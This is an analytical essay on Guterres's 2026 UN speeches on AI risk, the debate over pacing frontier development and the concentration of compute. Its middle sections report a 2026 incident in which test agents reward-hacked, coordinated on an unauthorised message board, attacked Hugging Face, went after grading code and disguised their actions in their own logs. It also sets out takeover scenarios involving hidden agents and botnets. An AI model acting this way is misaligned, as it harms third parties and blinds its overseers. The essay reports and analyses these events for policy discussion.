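Eleven days later, on 17 July, his emphasis was different again when he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping and other leaders attended. He called AI "humanity's greatest opportunity in the 21st century" and said it might also become "one of its greatest risks". Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) lists his three priorities, in order, as capacity in developing countries, international safety standards and the environment. He pointed out that a third of humanity was still offline and said "the defining question" was whether AI would reduce or reinforce inequalities.

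Tact may partly explain the difference from Geneva. China had nominated at least one centre for his capacity-building network, and a speech in Shanghai was a natural place to praise that work. He still addressed safety, asking governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management, grounded in international law. In September he turned that into an AI Risk Management Framework and added independent oversight.

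### 2017 and 2026 compared

Guterres's view of the problem changed less than the solutions he proposed. In 2017 he said governments were unprepared for AI, and in 2026 he said it was advancing faster than they could understand it. Throughout this period, he thought AI could do great good, never asked anyone to stop developing it, and wanted countries to deal with it through the UN. From 2018 on, he also consistently objected to machines that kill.

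Guterres became firmer about who had to act and how. In 2017 he invited everyone to a discussion, whereas in 2026 he asked the countries leading in AI to share safety information, test systems together and accept some form of independent oversight. He also changed his mind about the speed of AI development, or at least changed what he said about it publicly. In 2025 he told leaders that technology would not wait for them. A year later he asked for "responsible pacing", which assumes that governments and companies can slow the technology at least somewhat.

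Some of his demands got weaker. He stopped calling for the agency, and the reports of his last address don't mention the 2026 deadline for a weapons treaty. Jobs led his list of AI's harms in 2017 and 2018, but the reports of September 2026 mention jobs only where he recalled what he had said before.

Guterres did not clearly put safety ahead of development and inequality until September 2026. He framed his January speech around inequality. He leaned towards safety in Geneva and towards development in Shanghai, less than two weeks apart, so the order of his priorities partly depended on the audience. In the September address he put six requests about managing risk before the digital divide. He also made a distinction that was missing in January. According to Louis's report, he described power moving to corporations and individuals and then, separately, to machines, and gave the example of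 AI agents "going rogue". That example was the plainest reference to loss of control in his speeches up to then, though he made it only in passing. The danger from machines that he raised most often was still autonomous weapons, which people have to decide to build and use.

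## Is AI an existential threat, as Guterres says?

At a press conference on 16 September, six days before his last address, Guterres said that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and "the intolerable deepening of inequalities", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The ABC News report on his address probably took its list of existential threats from this remark. AI took up nearly half of his remarks that day, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

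Inequality isn't an existential threat in the strict sense, which also covers a permanent loss of control over AI. Climate change is a harder case, though it could kill a great many people without ending humanity. In his list, Guterres seems to use "existential" to mean one of the most serious dangers, which no country can handle alone. He had grouped such problems before, telling the General Assembly in January 2025 that conflict, inequality, the climate crisis and out-of-control technology could at worst "upend our very existence".

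"Runaway" is also ambiguous. It can refer to pace, as when Guterres said in July 2026 that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that companies were deploying it faster than anyone could keep up (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). It can also refer to a system that has escaped its operators, which is closer to the agents "going rogue" in his September address. Governments could deal with reckless deployment by slowing it down, but that would not bring back a system that had already escaped.

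Most of Guterres's remedies make sense even if AI isn't an "existential" threat in the strict sense. Sharing information on safety risks, testing systems together and agreeing on safeguards are reasonable precautions against any serious harm that crosses borders, such as an AI-run cyberattack on a foreign hospital. Even lesser dangers would justify protecting children. "Responsible pacing" is his most demanding request. He told reporters that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, and that slowing AI when the risks became too great would take "more than good intentions". Pacing is harder to justify because it also delays AI's benefits. With most technologies, people accept some accidents and learn from them, which works unless an accident is beyond repair. The case for pacing therefore depends on AI posing a danger that is at least very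 hard to reverse.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents disobeying their operators in 2026 took place at OpenAI in July, while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR, which evaluates AI models, later sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

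On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. While looking for ways to cheat, the agents given these tasks discovered that they could communicate. Roughly 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

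METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the test answers, which they had already found a way to produce. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer. They went ahead even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents disguised some of their actions in their own logs, always on a small scale.

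METR's report deals mostly with 7 to 13 July and relies on data from OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that were important to the report's conclusions. The investigators also had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The numbers are therefore approximate, and the account of motives is less certain than the account of events.

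The trouble began before the attack on Hugging Face and continued after it. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and that the company missed several chances to notice what was going on. On 19 July, after the period METR studied, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

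OpenAI at first regarded the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security failure. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the attack to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The company calls it the most severe activity of this kind it has found in its models. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, though similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

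### Were the agents "going rogue"?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, didn't think so. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view the system simply cheated. He spoke a day after OpenAI disclosed the incident and five weeks before METR published its findings. He was right that the agents were still trying to pass a test, and METR found no sign of malice. But nobody had asked them to work together, attack a real company or disguise their actions. Most people would say that a student who burgled an office to find out how an examiner gives marks had gone well beyond taking the exam. Guterres's phrase is a fair description of agents breaking the limits set for them, but it is misleading if it suggests a rebellion.

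Another objection to the word is that it downplays the company's responsibility. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that talk of rogue agents could thwart the official investigations by obscuring how such systems work. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Guterres would probably agree with much of this, since he told the Assembly that the danger was "technology without accountability". However, agents can behave in ways a company never intended even when the company was negligent.

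Whether OpenAI lost control of the agents depends on the definition. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's strict definition, it didn't, because it could still stop them. Under the Scientific Panel's broader one, people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI arguably met that description for a few days, because it didn't notice what the agents were doing and so didn't constrain them. That is still far from the permanent loss of control that would count as an existential disaster.

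### The Scientific Panel's brief

The Panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September, the day before Guterres's address. The brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel's Co-Chair, Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal that conflicts with human intentions, is able to act on that goal, and is in an environment that lets it do so. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes him as saying that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Hugging Face's systems were real, but the agents were taking a test when they broke into them, so his contrast with a laboratory is slightly overstated.

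The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the incident. The milder one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards in general are falling behind what AI can do. The more worrying one is that the way companies now train agents can give them aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may disobey safety instructions they have understood and then cover their tracks. If so, better security might not be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

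Training could produce such behaviour because developers partly reward a model for high scores. A model that gets a high score by cheating receives the same reward, so training may strengthen the habit. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward tampering when the model interferes with the scoring process itself, as many of the July agents spent days trying to do. A model trained this way can learn to pursue a high score rather than the useful work the score was supposed to measure.

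The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is confident about what happened. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings of "one possible route" to losing control, but does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The Panel says that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones, and it does not accept uncertainty about the future as evidence of safety.

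In July, the Panel had similarly said there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions (UN News, 2026). Engineers can rarely guarantee anything about a complex system, so this finding is weaker than it sounds. The Panel's finding that evidence of actual violations was accumulating is more telling.

Neither the Panel's press release nor its summary of the brief records any disagreement among the 40 members, but those who spoke about it stressed different things. Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but that these practices might not be enough for more capable agents. Bengio was more alarmed. Two days after the brief came out, he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent",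 according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The brief does not say the dangers are imminent. The other Co-Chair, Maria Ressa, had said in July that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". These are personal judgements by well-informed people, and they go further than the Panel's published findings.

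The brief makes no recommendations, in keeping with the Panel's mandate. However, it gives Guterres good support by finding that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Countries therefore have a practical reason to share information about AI failures, whether or not they think AI could cause human extinction.

### From a cheating agent to a threat to humanity

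Nothing the agents did in July came close to threatening humanity. The argument that later systems might do so depends on several further claims, some much better supported by evidence than others.

The evidence is strongest for misaligned aims. The July agents sought something that OpenAI did not want them to have, and many broke the rules in pursuing it, but their aim was only to beat a test. A system that endangered humanity would need an aim that outlasted a single task and took priority over obeying people. Those who expect such systems argue that almost any lasting goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a system would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no hostility towards people. The July agents lend this argument some support, since they sought information and concealment because both were useful to them. Their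 willingness to take risks for the group is also troubling, because it shows that an aim can extend beyond one agent's own task.

There is also solid evidence that the relevant capabilities are growing. According to the House of Lords Library, which does research for the upper house of the British parliament, the *International AI Safety Report* found that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to undermine oversight. The library also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in December 2025 that AI models were improving in some of the capabilities they would need to evade human control. The July incident went beyond what most people would call rudimentary. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none of them could have reached alone.

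The concern about self-improvement rests more on argument. AI already does part of the AI research at the leading companies. If each generation of systems builds a better one, capabilities might advance faster than anyone can test them. But no one has shown that this process would keep accelerating, and shortages of chips, money or time for experiments might slow it. The July incident provides little evidence either way, because the agents were sharing ways to cheat rather than building new models.

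The evidence on failed correction is mixed. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks. AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape from tests, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and researchers told the outlet that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. But people eventually noticed and stopped the agents, and outsiders then examined what had happened. An existential disaster would require correction to fail permanently. For example, agents might secretly keep running inside an AI company that continues to supply them with computing power and give them more of its work. Newer models might then join them and help hide them, though nobody has observed anything like this.

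Agents that controlled an AI company would still need power over things such as weapons, infrastructure or food supplies before they could threaten humanity. They might seize that power, or governments might already have given it to them by relying on AI to run armies and public services. Only argument supports this last step. The record of 2026 therefore supports the claim that AI could become an existential threat in the strict sense, but not that it already is one.

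### How likely do experts think it is?

Experts disagree about "when, if ever" an AI system actively escaping human control will become a significant risk, the House of Lords Library says. Their estimates differ so much partly because moderate disagreements about each step towards a disaster multiply. Suppose that a disaster requires four things: AI becomes capable enough, it improves itself rapidly, its aims are misaligned and people fail to correct it. Someone who thinks each is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, will put the overall risk at about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, the overall risk is about 6 percent, and at 20 percent each it is below 0.2 percent.

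Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest well-known survey on the question. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion between the two groups did little to bring their estimates closer.

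Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are a better guide to how widely opinions vary than to what experts think now. But even the superforecasters' figure, about 1 in 260, is high for human extinction.

### The sceptics

The most powerful sceptic is Donald Trump. The Otago Daily Times headlined its report *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*. In his address to the Assembly, Trump called AI "actually amazing" and said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," as Moyo reported. He did promise to monitor potential risks. His argument is about the consequences of coming second, which may well be serious. But the argument holds only if the winner can control what it has built, and people worried about loss of control doubt that.

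Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm it does already. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues replied to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that AI's harms were already real and came from the choices of people and companies, for example in exploiting workers and concentrating power. The usual reply that governments can worry about both is a little too easy, because governments have limited time and a dramatic future danger can crowd out a duller present one. Guterres tried to avoid that by asking for the protection of children and a narrower digital divide in the same address. Misaligned agents also harmed a real company in the July incident, which weakens the contrast between present and future dangers.

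The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the argument about loss of control more directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what systems may access. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a capable system can do great damage only if it has the means to act.

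The Panel's mild reading of the July incident fits this view well, because ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the trouble. But one of the world's leading AI companies did not take those precautions, so governments have good reason to require them even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and AI never becomes an existential threat.

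## Why did Guterres cite the alarm of AI developers, and how much does it prove?

Reporters only paraphrased what Guterres said about AI developers in his address, but he had made the same point more fully at his press conference on 16 September. He said that a growing number of the people building AI were "sounding the alarm" because AI was developing faster than their understanding of the risks. Some wanted a pause, he said, and many wanted guardrails. Xinhua quotes him as saying, "We cannot afford to ignore concerns that have been raised," especially by people on the "frontlines". He concluded that governments had to act, since their first duty was to protect their citizens.

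He had used this argument since 2023. It is useful to a Secretary-General, who has no technical authority of his own. Developers know the technology and, unlike the Scientific Panel, are free to ask for rules. They are also hard to dismiss as enemies of innovation.

Guterres named no one in the reported remarks, but the timing suggests whom he meant. Four days earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter on the same subject. Neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories asked for a pause, which is closer to what the 2023 open letter signed by Elon Musk demanded.

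### The July letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies. A copy of the signatory list saved that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and Amodei also signed.

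The signatories worried that AI would soon do much of the work of AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They thought society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter's only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

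The request is cautious. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes it as asking for the ability to brake if needed, and adds that the signatories disagreed with one another. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement, which thezvi also quotes, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

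More than a thousand people signed, which is impressive, but many of them worked for the same few employers and had probably reacted to the same incidents, so their signatures aren't all independent evidence. They also chose to sign, so the total doesn't show what share of their colleagues agreed.

### The September calls for a slowdown

By September the debate had moved from whether the industry should be able to slow down to whether it should do so now. Some of the pressure came from outside the companies. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on the pace of development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They said such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

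A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in their race to build models that can improve themselves, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

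He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
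3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are keeping to it.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He said he had changed his mind since 2023, when a slowdown made little sense because models couldn't act coherently in the world and researchers could have learned little from them about how agents go wrong. Researchers could now learn this from newer models, and he thought an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the danger.

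*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, whose company SpaceX was rapidly increasing its spending on AI, all posted their agreement on social media. Altman had expressed concern earlier. In July he said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the attack had led OpenAI to pause its own model training, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had also promised to support international work on deciding when development should slow or stop.

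Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Guterres was therefore right to say that "a growing number" of developers were alarmed, but claiming that the whole industry was alarmed would go too far.

### What the executives told the Security Council

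The day after Guterres's address, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council at a meeting that France had called. Altman came in person and the other two spoke by video.

Amodei and Altman both warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that the systems could fall into the wrong hands. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both also wanted to keep the power of AI from ending up with one company or one country. Altman said more about this, describing a possible world in which decisions are opaque and people feel that the technology is "being done to them".

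Their requests differed more. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons. He also asked for a way to verify what a model can do, and for common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control. Altman focused on what happens after something goes wrong. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share what they learned.

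Apart from the rule on biological weapons, most of these measures would help governments find out about dangers rather than directly restrict companies. They closely match what Guterres had asked of the leading AI countries the day before. Altman made a similar historical argument, saying in remarks quoted by BNN Bloomberg that countries that compete and don't much like each other had come together before over a powerful new technology. Both men were contradicting their own government, which told the same meeting that it opposed new global structures for AI.

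Unlike the other two executives, Delangue ran a company that had been the victim of the July attack, and many of the models it hosts are free for anyone to download. Press coverage concentrated on the other two, and Delangue's poor connection can't have helped him. He also had commercial interests, since Hugging Face had agreed to a takeover by the chip maker Nvidia, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Nvidia would presumably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

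### Reasons to believe them

Developers know things that nobody else does, because they see how a model behaves during training, months before the public can use it. OpenAI itself revealed that its agents had carried out the July attack, and Amodei disclosed in his essay that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

But their knowledge is a better guide to the present than to the future. Amodei is well placed to say how much of Anthropic's research AI already does, but he has less basis for predicting what a swarm of agents will be able to do in a year, because that depends on progress that hasn't happened yet and on how well the rest of the world defends itself. People who build a technology may also overestimate how fast it will change the world.

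The other reason to believe the developers is that they were speaking against their own interests. Courts give some weight to a statement that could harm the speaker, because people rarely make one unless they believe it. The head of an AI company who says that AI could endanger humanity invites regulation and gives lawyers a statement to quote against the company. Altman acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) have "significant costs" and would slow progress.

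The strength of this argument depends on what each person stood to lose. Coxon gave up a job at a leading company, so the warning is hard to explain as a commercial tactic. The employees who signed under their own names took a smaller risk, especially those whose chief executive had also signed. Amodei's call would hurt Anthropic less than it first appears. He wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since competitors would have to slow down too.

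### Reasons for suspicion

Critics have long accused AI companies of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains enough influence over its rules or regulator to make them serve the industry rather than the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a careful version of this case against Amodei. Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that it saw a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that competition between unregulated companies is dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

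Rules can also unintentionally favour established companies. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford offices for evaluators and a department to write safety cases, while a start-up may not be able to. A limit on the rate of progress would tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, in which Anthropic is near the top. Developers who release their models for anyone to download also worry because they cannot recall a model if a regulator later objects to it.

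Anthropic's conduct that summer gave these developers some grounds for concern. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed a July letter defending open models. Amodei instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. This might well improve security, and would also protect Anthropic's products from cheaper imitations. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated banning open models.

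Alarm can also be good publicity. A warning that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and some investors and customers may hear mainly that. Amodei came close to advertising when he told the Security Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing the risks he had just described. But publicity doesn't explain the whole campaign well, because an executive who wanted only attention would have little reason to invite outside inspectors into the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, had recommended an earlier essay by Amodei more for its remedies than for its warnings. This is a sensible way to read such documents, because a warning is easy to make, whereas a specific commitment can be expensive and outsiders can check whether the company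 keeps it.

Most awkwardly for both companies, they released new models between calling for a slowdown and addressing the Security Council. But neither had promised to stop. Altman had said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Both executives told the Council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, and Altman said OpenAI had done so before.

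This answer clears them of plain hypocrisy, but outsiders can't check it because they can't observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without its precautions. Altman also told the Council that OpenAI was not "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down. The July signatories had said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If they were right, he may not keep his promise if a competitor seriously challenges OpenAI.

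The companies' best reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that they asked others to supervise them. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and Amodei said that the risks were "bigger than any one company". OpenAI followed Anthropic in agreeing to admit outside evaluators, who would have access badges and company laptops. But a company can usually send away evaluators it admitted voluntarily, so the commitment would be much stronger if governments made it law.

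### What a listener may infer

A government may reasonably infer from the alarm alone that many people close to frontier AI think it could become very dangerous, and that the leading companies do not expect to solve the problem separately. That is enough to justify an investigation and inexpensive precautions such as incident reporting, even if some of the executives have mixed motives, since self-interest is a reason to check a claim but does not make it false.

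The alarm does not show how likely a disaster is, how soon one might come, or whether a slowdown would prevent it. Zuckerberg is also an insider with his own interests, so counting executives on each side cannot settle the matter. Amodei's botnet forecast, at least, is specific enough to test. Independent testers could measure, under controlled conditions, how well groups of agents break into computers and stay hidden, and whether that ability is growing as fast as he expects.

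Developers' statements are an especially poor guide to what the rules should be. An engineer may be right about a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits their employer. Governments would need advice from people who don't stand to gain, including advice on how the rules would affect smaller companies and open models. The executives' statements are also of little relevance to much of what Guterres wanted, such as a narrower digital divide.

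Independent evidence is still hard to get. METR's investigation of the July attack is far better evidence than any executive's speech, but METR depended on OpenAI's data, and the Scientific Panel has no power to demand data. Until governments give an independent body that power, developers will supply most of the evidence used to check their own warnings.

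## Does power now rest on data, compute and algorithms?

AI companies supply most of the evidence about their models because they own the models and the computers that run them. Guterres described that ownership as a new kind of power. He claimed that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine the balance of power, as territory, industry and finance used to. Moyo quotes him as calling this power "highly-concentrated".

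ИноСМИ's *Путь к многополярности* (2026), the Russian translation of Mahmud's text, supports his order for the four tests of power, which puts AI last. Guterres also qualified his own claim, saying that military, economic and technological power cannot guarantee peace, stability or security on their own (SAnews, *The world must govern power through law, not force*, 2026).

There is good evidence that a few countries and companies hold most of the new power, but much weaker evidence that territory, industry and finance matter less than before.

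### What each input does

A language model starts out as a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The texts are the data, the procedures for building and adjusting the model are the algorithms, and compute is the processing power used for the arithmetic.

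A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. A leading AI chip from 2023 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 475 years, and ten thousand could finish in 17 days. The rule leaves out failed experiments, later training on practice tasks and the computing needed to serve customers.

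Compute is the easiest input to hoard, because nobody else can use a chip while its owner is using it. But newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a company has to keep buying.

Data is harder to hoard. Anyone can copy it, and much of the text behind the first chatbots came from public web pages, but this may be changing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Private data then becomes more valuable. For example, only the company that runs a chatbot has the records of how hundreds of millions of people use it.

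Algorithms spread more easily than data or compute. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Companies publish less today, but their researchers still change employers and take what they know with them. In Geneva in July, Guterres had listed computing power, data and "talent", according to the United Nations text. That may be the better list, because people who can devise good new algorithms are scarcer than descriptions of existing ones. A developer can keep a finished model's parameters secret, but anyone who gets a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

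### How concentrated is compute?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gives the best-known estimate of national shares. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in the paper's dataset in March 2025, and China had about 15 percent. Companies owned 80 percent of that performance, up from 40 percent in 2019, when universities and governments still had a large share. These percentages are rough because the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. The New York Times reported in June 2025, using University of Oxford research, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

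The gap between the two leaders, the United States and China, is also wide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). The estimate compares only two sites, and China might make up some of the difference with many smaller ones.

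Company spending supports the same conclusion. Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in October. Together, that is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count. Some of the money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but very few governments could spend even half as much.

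The supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. No single country controls the whole supply chain, though several could interrupt it.

### The old sources of power

Compute depends largely on territory, industry and finance, so it does not replace them. A data centre needs land, cooling water and a great deal of electricity. According to Johnson, Guterres said in July that data centres use more electricity than most countries. In September, residents of the Indonesian island of Batam protested against data centres during a water crisis, The Jakarta Post reported.

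Industry may be the tightest limit. Epoch AI found that China had abundant energy for its data centres, but that Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips were less energy-efficient. China is trying to close the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. But running a model for customers is usually less demanding than training a new one.

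Money matters at least as much as before. The building boom had pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by October, according to The Next Web, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Although they are among the richest companies in the world, they now depend partly on the patience of lenders and shareholders.

The world's most advanced chips are made mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as its own, so AI has made that old territorial dispute far more important.

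Guterres's history would therefore be more accurate if it said that land, energy, factories and capital now give a country more power if it can turn them into compute. Some countries cannot do this on their own. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have plenty of money and energy, but in 2025 they still needed American export licences to buy Nvidia's best chips.

### Cheaper methods and open models

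Better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a result that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. DeepSeek became the famous example when it reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. The figure excluded earlier research and the purchase of the chips, but it was still far below what most people had expected.

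Developers can also publish a model's parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download, run and modify. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap differs from task to task. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but at ten times the cost. The Rundown AI, which reported these results, noted that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

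A hospital or a tax office can probably manage with a model that is a few months old, but a country worried about AI-run cyberattacks may find that delay alarming. Owners of huge data centres can also use the more efficient methods to train even more capable models or run far more agents at once. So basic and mid-level abilities spread quickly, while whoever has the most compute keeps the lead at the frontier.

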